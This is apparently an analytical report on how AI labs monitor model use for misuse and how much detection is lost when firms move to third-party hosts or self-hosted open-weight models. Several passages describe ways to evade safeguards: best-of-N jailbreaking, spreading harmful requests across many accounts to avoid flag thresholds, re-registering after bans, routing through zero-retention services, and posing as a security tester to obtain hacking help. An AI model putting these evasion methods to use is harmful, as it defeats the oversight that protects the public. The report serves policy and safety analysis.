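A researcher could compare application firms in a market that a lab entered with similar firms in a market it did not enter. Claude Design is a suitable case. The affected group would be companies that sell design software built on AI models. The comparison group might be companies that sell translation or scheduling software, provided that Anthropic had not launched a product in that market. The researcher would match firms on size, growth in token use, spending per customer and number of suppliers, then record where each firm sent its requests before and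 after April 2026.

The result might look like this, with invented figures for the share of requests going to each type of supplier.

| Supplier | Design firms, before and after | Comparison firms, before and after | Estimated effect of the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60% to 45% | 55% to 48% | −8 points |
| Other labs | 25% to 27% | 30% to 29% | +3 points |
| Open-weight models at third-party hosts | 13% to 23% | 13% to 20% | +3 points |
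| Self-hosted models | 2% to 5% | 2% to 3% | +2 points |

The design firms in this example increased their use of open-weight models, both hosted and self-hosted, by 13 percentage points. The comparison firms increased theirs by eight points without any launch in their market. Competition would explain five of the 13 points, and cheaper or better models and the other general causes would explain the rest. Anthropic would have lost eight points because of the launch, more than the five that open-weight models gained from it, because some firms went to another lab.

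Listing each supplier separately matters for oversight, because a fall in Anthropic's share alone would not show whether requests had gone to OpenAI, to Fireworks or to a firm's own machines. A study should also record the total number of requests, since a growing firm could send Anthropic a smaller share of its requests and still send it more than before.

It is hard to tell whether competition causes firms to move, mainly because labs choose which markets to enter. Amazon picked products that were already selling well, and a lab probably prefers markets where customers spend heavily on AI. Those customers have the most reason to look for a cheaper model even if the lab stays out. It helps to compare firms in markets the lab entered with firms that spend similar amounts in other markets, and to check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the lab launched its product.

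Comparison firms may also react. The founders in The Wall Street Journal's account feared that labs would enter their markets next. If a translation company cut its use of Claude for that reason, the study would understate the effect. The study could check for this by separating comparison firms whose products a lab could easily copy from those that depend on something the lab lacks, such as exclusive data or a physical service.

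Other events could also distort the comparison. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in the same month as Claude Design. If the new model was especially good at design work, design firms might have used it more, which would hide any loss of trust. Fable 5's suspension followed in June and Kimi K3 in July. Both affected the two groups, but perhaps not equally. Ending the study in early June would avoid them, but Harvey needed two months just to train Tenet, so a study that short would detect firms that changed a routing rule and miss those that built a model.

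Repeating the comparison for several launches would help rule out other causes, because other events would be unlikely to coincide with each one. The researcher could also look at a launch by a company that supplies no models to the firms it competes with. If design firms cut their use of Claude after Anthropic's launch but not after an equally threatening product from an ordinary software company, their dependence on a competitor would be the likely reason.

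Gateways such as OpenRouter and Vercel hold much of the necessary data, but not for self-hosted models, so the researcher would also need some firms' own records. Those firms would want to stay anonymous. A few very large customers could dominate the totals, so the study should report the typical firm's change alongside the change across all requests.

The adoption figures from OpenRouter, Vercel, Databricks and Ramp don't show whether firms are moving because the labs compete with them, since they don't separate firms whose markets a lab has entered from other firms. The reporting on Cursor, Harvey and SmartBear cites no study that makes this comparison, though one may exist. The closest work on an earlier platform is Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi's study of Apple's Files app.

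## What do labs detect by monitoring use of their models?

When a firm leaves a lab for any reason, the loss to safety depends on what the lab could detect while the firm was a customer. Monitoring has helped the labs find espionage, fraud and risky research on viruses. But a lab learns less about people who use its models through another company's product than about people who use its own apps, and many business customers want the lab to store none of their data.

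### From request to ban

Labs first check a request as it arrives. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. These are programs trained to recognise a type of content, and they can block a request or flag it for a closer look.

The lab then stores the exchange. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts, responses and classifier results from its API for up to 30 days. Anthropic deletes its API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* Both labs keep material longer if the law requires it or they need it to deal with abuse.

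Stored records let automated systems compare requests. Anthropic also searches account data for signs that many accounts belong to one reseller, and tries to trace those accounts to an organisation so it can act against them all together. C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude* also mentions hierarchical summarisation, which combines summaries of many interactions to reveal large campaigns such as influence operations.

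Human investigators take over when something looks serious. Some of their leads come from outside the lab. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists partners and public sources as well as the company's own detection tools.

Anthropic may then warn the user or suspend or close the account, sometimes after demanding proof of identity. It shares some cases with governments and other labs. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). About 84% of those came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images.

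### Why one request is often not enough

Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of a person planning a break-in, who might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. A network administrator could ask either question, but the two together are more suspicious than either alone.

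In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If each version had a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 300 would succeed would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A system that judged each attempt separately would not detect the repetition. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites this kind of attack as a reason to store requests.

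Comparing requests also reduces false alarms. Suppose 500,000 accounts send 20 requests each, and 50 of the accounts send only harmful ones. A classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones.

| Rule | Harmful use found | Innocent use flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate every flagged request | 900 of 1,000 requests | About 10,000 requests |
| Investigate accounts with at least three flags | All 50 accounts | Less than one account on average |

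Under the first rule, more than 90% of the investigators' work would concern innocent people. The second rule nearly eliminates that wasted work, but these invented figures overstate its benefit because they are based on the assumption that innocent people are flagged at random. In practice, a legitimate security researcher might set off the classifier every day.

An attacker who knew the second rule could open 1,000 accounts and send one harmful request from each, so no account reached three flags. The lab would then have to link the accounts through something they shared, such as a payment card, a network address or similar wording.

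### Clio and its successor

Anthropic's best-known tool for finding patterns across accounts is Clio, which the company's researchers described in *Clio* (2024). Anthropic designed it to analyse how people use Claude without anyone reading the conversations. It works in five steps.

1. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers set questions about each one, such as what task the user is working on, leaving out names and other identifying details.
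2. Software groups similar answers into clusters.
3. Claude writes a short description of each cluster.
4. The system discards clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts.
5. Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, describes this check as a score from one to five.

In September 2024, Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. Anthropic said no individual conversation had broken its rules. Staff who use Clio for research see only descriptions and totals. Anthropic allows closer review for safety work, but only by staff who need it.

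In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, use Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. When the tool finds violations, Anthropic passes the aggregate results to its Safeguards team, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

These results are better treated as leads than as measurements of misuse. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will report a fault even in a harmless one. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", and says Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading clusters. The privacy protections seem to have worked better.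 Testers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source tool.

The results in the original *Clio* paper and the 2026 studies included no business or API customers, so these datasets would lose nothing if an application firm stopped using Claude. Anthropic's enforcement does cover API customers, so the firm's departure would instead reduce Anthropic's ability to detect misuse.

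### What monitoring has caught

In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have looked for mutations that help the chikungunya virus spread and escape the immune system. The application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute, which led Anthropic to investigate further.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised its location, used a service with zero data retention so that nobody stored the content, and sent a competitor's model the prompts that Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and the same research could help with vaccines.

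The developers left evidence because they also used Claude to build the platform, through accounts that stored data. If they had done all their work inside the zero-retention service, Anthropic would have had much less evidence.

A network of more than 20 dating apps was harder to recognise from its prompts. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people who chatted with at least 25,000 users, in an app advertised as fully human. The company behind it hired real people for video calls and charged users to keep talking. According to Anthropic, the instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the charges or the deception. The instructions told Claude never to admit it was automated, but a role-play app might do the same.

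Anthropic does not say how it detected the dating apps. It says that most of the accounts belonged to Chinese reseller networks, and that general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts. Those checks would work even if every message looked harmless.

Some users reveal covert operations through what they ask a model to do. One person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same person also had it edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported. Those routine reports revealed more than the refused request did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says investigators then found online activity consistent with some of the tactics in the person's requests.

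Other cases depend on outside information. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) traces the discovery of a Cambodian fraud network to a tip from WhatsApp. In *Cyber Operation* (2025), one clue was an email address used to register a ChatGPT account and, reportedly, to send phishing messages. OpenAI's records were still useful in both cases, because a lab can do little with a tip about a criminal if it has no account to match it with.

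Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on break-ins that Google's security staff investigated as well as on use of Gemini. In May 2026, Google announced that it had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a previously unknown software flaw) that it believed AI had helped develop. Investigators can find an attacker's code without seeing the attacker's prompts, so not everything in the labs' threat reports is evidence for the value of monitoring a model.

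### When requests go somewhere unexpected

Anthropic has also caught rival labs training their models on Claude's answers. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a campaign by Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign used over 3,500 fraudulent accounts and made nearly three million exchanges a day.

Anthropic also says that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Customers who had chosen a Chinese model, perhaps to avoid Anthropic, were sending Anthropic their data without knowing it. This account comes from Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot.

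This would not affect a firm that ran Kimi's downloaded weights itself or used a separate host such as Fireworks. But it means that choosing a model from a menu doesn't guarantee which company will receive the request.

### What the ban counts show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It didn't break down the published total by reason, and the banned accounts could include spam accounts and people in unsupported countries as well as criminals. Far fewer bans are for well-documented hacking. In a separate study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over the year to March 2026, chosen because it had enough detail to assess the attackers' methods.

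OpenAI counts networks instead, and disrupted and reported more than 40 between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Google (2026) reported disabling accounts that hackers and others had misused, but its February announcement gives no total. The three companies' figures therefore can't show which of them monitors best.

An account doesn't always correspond to one user. Anthropic says Alibaba controlled one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts. Another account, which Anthropic linked to research on the smallpox family of viruses, belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers.

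A lab can't tell from the number of accounts it bans how much misuse it missed. Suppose it bans 500 of the 1,000 accounts that misuse its model in one six-month period, then 800 of 2,000 in the next. Bans rise by 60%, but the share caught falls from 50% to 40%. A lab could estimate that share by having testers imitate attackers and counting how many it catches, though real attackers may behave differently.

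Appeals give a rough idea of how often labs ban accounts by mistake. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the same half-year and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the appeals but less than 0.4% of the bans in that period. The true error rate could be higher, because some people who lose an account unfairly will open another or use a different product instead of appealing.

### Where banned users go

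A determined user who is banned can often find another account. The operator of the life-science platform lost access in May and was back within days. Within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities, while its customers continued to reach Claude through companies with zero data retention. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool.

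Some users move to weaker models or other labs to avoid safeguards. One researcher working on a dangerous bird flu used two of Anthropic's older, less capable models because stronger ones would have blocked the work. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks, but Anthropic judged that they gave mainly clerical help. Staff at another Chinese lab, Zhipu, gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5 and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's best model, which they considered less well protected.

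Anthropic knew about these moves because they left traces on its systems. It would probably have known nothing about a user who left for an open-weight model on a private server. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that threat actors increasingly used several models, so a lab often sees only one part of an operation. A ban can still be worthwhile if it slows the user down or forces them onto a worse model, but the number of bans doesn't measure either effect.

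### What the labs cannot see

An application firm's requests reach the lab under the firm's account. Unless the firm passes along a label for each user, the lab can't tell whether two suspicious requests came from the same person. It may have to ask the firm, or threaten to cut off all of the firm's users to stop one. The firm knows who its users are but may not be looking for misuse.

Stolen credentials cause a similar problem. An attacker who takes a company's API key can use the model at that company's expense, and the lab's records show the company as the user. Anthropic describes a month-long campaign in which one hacker switched between stolen keys so that the attacks would blend in with the owners' normal traffic.

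Under zero data retention, a lab doesn't keep the records it would need to detect a pattern across interactions. According to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's existing checks for these customers apply to each interaction separately. Customers need OpenAI's approval for the arrangement and are responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules.

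Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that appear to show child sexual abuse. It can also end a customer's zero retention for particular models, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then store and review content that its classifiers flag.

According to Anthropic, when a customer uses one of its most capable models through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's cloud, the stored data stays with that cloud company. This may have changed since June, when an Amazon launch announcement, quoted by a commenter on Hacker News, warned that data would leave Amazon's security boundary.

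The customer's existing retention settings still apply to Anthropic's other models. Anthropic also says it runs its checks for known child abuse images on its "first-party services", which suggests that they may not cover models sold through cloud companies. A lab can therefore see less of how its models are used when customers move from its own API to a cloud company's, even if they all keep using its models.

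### The objection to Fable 5's retention rule

Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule on 9 June 2026, along with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Most customers saw no change, since Anthropic already stored their data. But the rule overrode the agreements of customers who had negotiated zero retention, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic had predicted in a risk report that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", Channel Insider reported.

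One objection was that a bank or hospital that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify its own customers and rewrite their contracts. Another, Antipov reports, was the fear that Anthropic would use the stored data to build competing products.

Anthropic says its employees cannot browse the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers may read content that automated systems flag. Anthropic says that each access is recorded in a log the reviewers cannot alter. A start-up that tests computer security would probably trigger those systems far more often than a design company, so this exception matters most to firms whose legitimate work resembles misuse.

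Anthropic's promise not to train new models on the data doesn't cover studying the data for product ideas. But according to a commenter in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, Anthropic made a broader promise at launch not to use the data "for any non-safety-related purpose". That would rule out product research, if Anthropic keeps to it.

Customers can't easily check that it does. Eligible organisations can ask for logs of access to their data and control the encryption keys, which gives them better evidence than a promise. But a firm worried about a competitor has reason to prefer a system in which the competitor never holds the data.

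### Monitoring without handing over the data

On 19 August, OpenAI announced a misuse-monitoring system called Private Safety Processing. Customers keep their prompts and responses on infrastructure they control, or encrypted on OpenAI's servers with keys that only the customers hold. Automated software searches related interactions for signs of misuse and reports only the type and severity of any problem to OpenAI. The customer receives the full alert and may share the content to appeal. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the announcement with Anthropic's rule requiring data logs.

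Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, less than three months after Fable 5's launch. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called this a reversal after pressure from businesses. The headline overstates the change, because 30-day storage was still the default in November. Until the new system is ready, Anthropic offers eligible customers zero retention on its Fable models for their own internal applications. Companies that build products on Claude can offer zero retention to their business customers only under terms agreed with Anthropic.

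| Arrangement | Where the records are | Who can review flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Standard API | With the lab, usually for up to 30 days | The lab |
| Zero data retention | Nowhere, with narrow exceptions | Nobody, with narrow exceptions |
| Anthropic's default for Fable and Mythos | With Anthropic or the cloud company, for at least 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer |
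| Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI | The customer, while OpenAI learns the type and severity |

Anthropic says it designed its system with more than 100 customers, so the work may have started before OpenAI's announcement. The system's supporters include Rogo, a finance start-up that competes with Anthropic's finance plugins, and Cognition, which now owns Windsurf. Anthropic chose which endorsements to publish, but support from two application firms suggests that control over data can ease the distrust that competition creates.

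The weakness is that Anthropic sends the flags to the customer, whose staff "take it from there". This works well if an employee is misusing the model or someone has stolen the customer's API key, since the customer wants to stop both. It would fail with a customer that set out to evade the checks, as the life-science platform did. Anthropic can reduce that risk by restricting the system to customers it has vetted. OpenAI's version is safer in this respect because OpenAI still gets a signal it can act on.

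Attacks spread across several unrelated customers may also be harder to find if each customer keeps its own records. The software can compare everything in one bank's storage, but it would need some way to connect that with activity at another company.

Customers won these changes while continuing to buy from the labs. Their ability to leave discourages a lab from giving poor service to those it competes with, and it also limits how much monitoring the lab can impose on them. A lab that insists on reading everything may lose the customer, and then it can't run even real-time checks on that customer's use. If the new systems detect misuse about as well as stored logs did, the labs will have given up little to keep these customers. Neither company's announcement includes a test of how much misuse the new systems miss.

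## Who can detect misuse once a firm runs its own model?

An application firm that runs its own model is the only company that receives its users' requests. But third-party hosts probably run most large open-weight models, and they can examine requests if they choose to. How much the move reduces safety therefore depends on whether hosts and firms take over the checking that labs used to do.

### What each company could see

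| Arrangement | Outside company that could detect misuse | What it receives | What makes it look |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own API | The lab | Prompts and outputs, often without the end user's identity | The lab's own policies |
| The lab's model, resold by a cloud company | The cloud company, and sometimes the lab | The same | For some models, a condition set by the lab |
| An open-weight model at a third-party host | The host | The same | Mostly the host's own choice |
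| An open-weight model run by the firm itself | None | Nothing | Nothing |

Child abuse material is an exception to these rules. OpenAI says the law requires it and other frontier model providers to report apparent cases. But a duty to report the cases a company finds does not by itself require the company to search for them.

A lab that sells its model through a cloud company can require that company to check for misuse. To use Claude Fable 5 or its successors through Amazon's Bedrock service, a customer must let Amazon store prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and let Amazon's staff review them. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic requires this review for access, but Amazon does not currently share the content with Anthropic. Amazon stores nothing when a customer uses Claude Opus 4.8, regardless of the customer's settings.

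Google Cloud keeps a log of every prompt and response for up to 30 days when a customer uses Claude Fable, Claude Mythos or any of four OpenAI model lines. Google and the model's developer both run automated checks on those logs. Google also tells customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that they must share the data with Anthropic, but Anthropic says the stored data stays with the cloud company. One of these descriptions may be out of date.

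These checks exist largely because a lab insisted on them. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, stores no inputs or outputs for the outside models it resells, but customers who want Fable must accept 30-day retention. The developer of an open-weight model could write a similar condition into its licence, but it would struggle to find out whether people who had downloaded the weights were obeying it.

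A firm that self-hosts on rented machines still depends on the company that owns them. With Microsoft's managed compute service, for example, the model's weights are stored on dedicated virtual machines that the customer manages. The cloud company doesn't need to read the requests, but it could switch the machines off if someone reported an attack coming from them.

### What third-party hosts keep and check

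Fireworks AI, which Cursor and Harvey both use, does not store prompts or outputs for open models unless the customer asks it to. According to Fireworks AI's *Zero Data Retention*, it logs only metadata, such as the number of tokens in a request. However, its Response API keeps whole conversations for 30 days unless the customer turns this off. A host can also check requests as it processes them, without storing them. Fireworks may do this, but its retention policy does not mention it.

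Together AI's terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, make customers responsible for all their content and output and let them turn on zero data retention by answering "No" to a question in their settings.

OpenRouter, which passes requests on to model hosts, keeps metadata but not prompts by default. It says it will screen requests for child sexual abuse material even when the customer has chosen zero retention, and may keep flagged requests for human review. It also sorts a small sample of prompts into categories, without linking them to an account, to report how people use models.

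| Service | What it keeps for open-weight models by default | Checks it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | Metadata, plus conversations in one interface | None in its retention policy |
| Together AI | Depends on the customer's settings | None in the quoted terms |
| OpenRouter | Metadata | Screening for child abuse material |
| Google's Vertex platform | Possibly prompts, to prevent abuse | Abuse monitoring |
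| Amazon Bedrock | Nothing, for models that permit zero retention | Possible automated abuse detection |

The entry for Vertex comes from OpenRouter's description of Google's policy. Google has the strictest written policy of the five, but its ordinary rules have a large gap. For most of its own models, Google may log prompts that its classifiers flag and keep them for up to 90 days, though customers that have signed a master agreement with Google Cloud are exempt by default.

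When two companies provide a service together, it can be unclear which one is supposed to look for misuse. Customers of Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI products, can run open-weight models on Fireworks' machines. Microsoft applies a default content filter, which the customer can swap for another. Microsoft does not evaluate the safety of these models, and holds customers "solely responsible" for deciding whether a model suits their purpose. The service was still in preview, so these terms may change.

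A user who uploads a known abuse image might therefore trigger a check at some hosts. Someone who spreads a cyberattack over many harmless-looking requests probably wouldn't, because most of these hosts keep no text to compare. The hosts could still notice a sudden surge in use or several accounts that share a payment card.

Hosts also have a commercial reason not to keep more prompts. OpenRouter publishes each host's retention policy so that customers can avoid hosts whose policies they dislike. When an enterprise customer asks for zero retention, OpenRouter by default also avoids Google services that may keep flagged prompts. A host that began storing prompts for safety reasons could lose those customers to one that didn't.

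### Two kinds of loss

Suppose 30% of the work now done on the labs' models moves to open-weight models, and four-fifths of that share goes to third-party hosts.

| Where the work runs | Share of all work | Outside company that could look |
|---|---|---|
| The labs | 70% | The lab or its cloud partner |
| Third-party hosts | 30% × 4/5 = 24% | The host |
| Firms' own machines | 30% × 1/5 = 6% | None |

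The labs can no longer see 30% of the work, but only 6% of it runs where no outside company could look. Even a legal order to every host would not reach that 6%. The 30% figure matters most for what labs learn about how AI is used and for their ability to link related accounts.

Hosts can inspect the work they run, but they don't necessarily do so. If they checked only a quarter of it, they would examine 6% of all work and leave 18% unexamined. Including the 6% on firms' own machines, outsiders would leave 24% of all work unexamined. Hosts' limited checking would account for three times as much of that unexamined work as self-hosting.

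The labs had incomplete records of this work even before it moved. If 30% of all work moved and a third of that had run under zero data retention, the labs lose real-time checks on the full 30% but stored records for only 20%.

### What a firm can do for itself

A self-hosting firm can rebuild much of a lab's monitoring. It can first require every user and program to log in, so that each request has a known source, and keep the server off the public internet. It can then log prompts and outputs under the user's account and restrict which staff may read the logs.

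The firm can also run a separate safety classifier on the model's inputs and outputs. The classifier keeps working when a user talks the main model out of refusing. The AWS Security Blog recommends extra input checks of this kind to detect problematic users and patterns as well as problematic content. If the model can use tools, the firm can limit which ones, so that a manipulated model can't delete files or send email.

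The application firm has an advantage over the lab because it knows its customers. A legal software company knows which law firm each user works for and how long that firm has been a client. If a user suddenly starts asking for help with malware, the software company can call the user's employer.

But someone has to review the requests that a classifier flags. If a firm handles 200,000 requests a day and its classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones, it would have about 200 false alarms daily. A lab can spread the cost of investigators over thousands of customers, and its investigators will have seen more attacks.

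Some application firms also promise their users not to keep the records. The code editor Zed does not retain prompts by default and requires zero retention from the suppliers of its hosted models, except where a lab such as Anthropic insists on keeping data for safety. If Zed moved users of these hosted models to its own model and kept its promise, nobody would have a history of prompts to search for misuse. However, the labs already keep no such history for most of the models Zed offers.

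### Servers open to the internet

There is little direct evidence of how many self-hosting firms take these precautions. Maor (2026) argues in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many organisations adopting open-weight models are not addressing the risks, but this is an opinion article. The best measurements are of the most basic failure, which is leaving a model server open to anyone on the internet.

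SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that a joint scan with the internet-mapping company Censys found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. All of them ran Ollama, a popular program for using models on one's own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to everyone.

The scan recorded 36% of the servers only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Nearly half of the servers offered models that could call tools, so a stranger might be able to make them run code or reach other systems.

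Other scans give very different totals.

- *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) counted 320,102 publicly accessible services in April 2025, but it covered 15 kinds of software.
- Cisco found just over 1,100 Ollama servers through the search engine Shodan, about 20% of which were actively hosting models that outsiders could use.
- insecurestack, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, repeated Cisco's search in April 2026 and found over 25,000, about 7,600 of them in the European Union.

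The last two figures suggest a 22-fold rise in about seven months, but Shodan had become better at recognising these servers, so the real growth was probably smaller. SentinelLABS's total is higher partly because it counts every server seen over 293 days, while a Shodan search counts only those visible at one moment.

Most of these servers probably don't belong to application firms. They typically run small models, with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and by one classification 56% of them were on telecom networks, which include home connections. A firm running a model as large as Kimi K3 would be less likely to forget about its servers. But about a third of the servers were on the largest cloud companies' networks, so some probably belong to businesses. The scans can't show what share of self-hosters are careless, because they don't detect properly secured servers.

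Attackers are looking for these machines too. Between February and June 2026, decoy servers run by Zenity Labs received tens of thousands of requests checking whether they were live and which models they offered. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that by October, attackers had built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Besides escaping monitoring, a badly secured server can therefore give criminals free use of a model under someone else's address.

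It can also be hard to find anyone to warn. SentinelLABS could not classify the network for 16% to 19% of its data, depending on the method. Nobody can disable a computer in someone's home the way a cloud company can disable a customer's machine.

### How much misuse would leave with the firms?

Most of the companies that move are ordinary businesses, and few are likely to be planning a crime. Suppose the 30% of work that leaves the labs contains misuse at a tenth of the rate in the work that stays. For every 70 cases of misuse that stay with the labs, three leave, so the labs can no longer detect 3/73, or about 4%, of all misuse. On this assumption, the loss to safety is much smaller than the loss of traffic.

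The result changes if people who want to avoid detection are the most eager to leave. If the departing work contained misuse at twice the rate of the rest, 60 cases would leave for every 70 that stayed, and the labs would no longer be able to see 46% of the misuse. The life-science platform that Anthropic investigated was such a business, since it already used another company's model for prompts that Claude would refuse. There is no good estimate of the real rate, but most firms that leave to save money or avoid a competitor should be closer to the first scenario.

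Even if a firm is honest, a coding product with a million users will almost certainly have some who want help breaking into computers. If the firm doesn't check for misuse, moving to its own model removes whatever protection the lab was providing.

The ability to detect patterns across several firms is harder to replace. An attacker might use six coding products and send one suspicious request through each. If all six run on Claude, Anthropic could connect the requests by their similar wording, even though they arrive under six business accounts. If four of the firms move to separate hosts or their own machines, Anthropic sees two requests, and each new host or self-hosting firm sees one. If they all investigate only after three related flags, nobody would look into the attacker, even if every firm monitored its own product carefully.

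Commercial demand could also do harm indirectly by paying for better open models, which criminals can download as easily as businesses can. The money involved is large. Gillin reports that the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter for $7.5 billion in August 2026, and that Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion in September for Hugging Face, which hosts more than 3 million models. Once a developer releases a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards trained into it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the site held over 6,500 models labelled as altered in this way.

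One firm's switch adds little to this. Much of what the firm pays goes to the host, and if it downloads the weights it may pay the developer nothing. Developers also release weights for other reasons, such as winning users from established labs. The effect is more plausible for the industry as a whole, because a large market gives developers a reason to keep publishing weights and hosts a reason to make the models cheaper to run.

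### Documented misuse of open-weight models

Hackers use these models. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports findings from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm that obtained scripts and logs from groups linked to the Chinese government. One group, Grimfengxi, used DeepSeek to write code that exploits software flaws. Another, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek. A third, Teleboyi, used DeepSeek to map a company's web domains.

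TeamT5 says state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do routine tasks and develop malicious software. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, and the researchers could not always identify which model the groups used. TeamT5 attributes DeepSeek's popularity to low running costs and weak safeguards against hacking.

They had not yet recorded an attack that used Kimi K3, which they believe costs too much for hackers to run. For now, the best open models may therefore help criminals less than you would expect from their test scores. High costs are unlikely to deter hackers for long, because prices are falling quickly. Mozilla found that the price of the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year.

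Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented one hacker's methods in more detail. In a session on 7 May 2026, an AI agent running on DeepSeek searched for vulnerable systems, downloaded public attack code and tried to use it. Unit 42 recovered no further instructions to the agent for these steps. The attempts failed because the targets lacked the settings the attacks needed. Working by hand, the hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers at other organisations.

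This hacker sent requests to DeepSeek's own API instead of self-hosting the model, so DeepSeek could have examined them, though Unit 42 does not say whether it did. Reports of "open-weight misuse" can therefore describe activity that a company could have seen.

Unit 42 discovered the operation by luck, after the agent accidentally put the hacker's files on the open internet. OpenAI had already detected part of it before Unit 42 shared any findings. Its models refused some requests, and after repeated attempts the company disabled an account that it believes belonged to the campaign. This did not end the campaign, because the hacker could use DeepSeek instead.

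Determined hackers have also misused closed models. TeamT5 describes a group that posed as an engineer running security tests to get Claude Code's help in moving through a Taiwanese technology company's systems. Lawfare describes a hacker who met very little resistance from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and argues that a locally hosted Qwen model could now do the same job. If refusals are this easy to avoid, the bigger difference between a lab's model and a private copy may be that the lab can close the hacker's account and usually has records to investigate.

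These cases show that open-weight models are useful to attackers, which is a reason to worry about better ones. But none involves users misusing a legitimate application firm's product after the firm left a lab, so there is no evidence here that such departures have caused attacks. That is weak reassurance, because this kind of misuse would be hard to detect. TeamT5 and Unit 42 both relied on material that hackers had left behind, and a small fraud run through an unmonitored product might leave none.

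### What could replace the labs' monitoring?

Companies can share what they learn about attackers. Unit 42 passed its findings to OpenAI and to other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies. A host that receives such a warning can search its accounts for a name, email address or payment card, but it can't search for the attacker's wording if it stores no prompts. A self-hosting firm can act on the warning only if it kept its own logs. Warnings also tend to come after at least one attack.

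Governments could require hosts to check for serious misuse. OpenRouter's planned screening of zero-retention traffic suggests this is technically possible even when customers want nothing stored. Finding an attack spread over many requests is harder, because the host would have to keep some record for a time. Amazon's review of Fable traffic is a precedent, since Amazon keeps the data as host and the model's developer never sees it.

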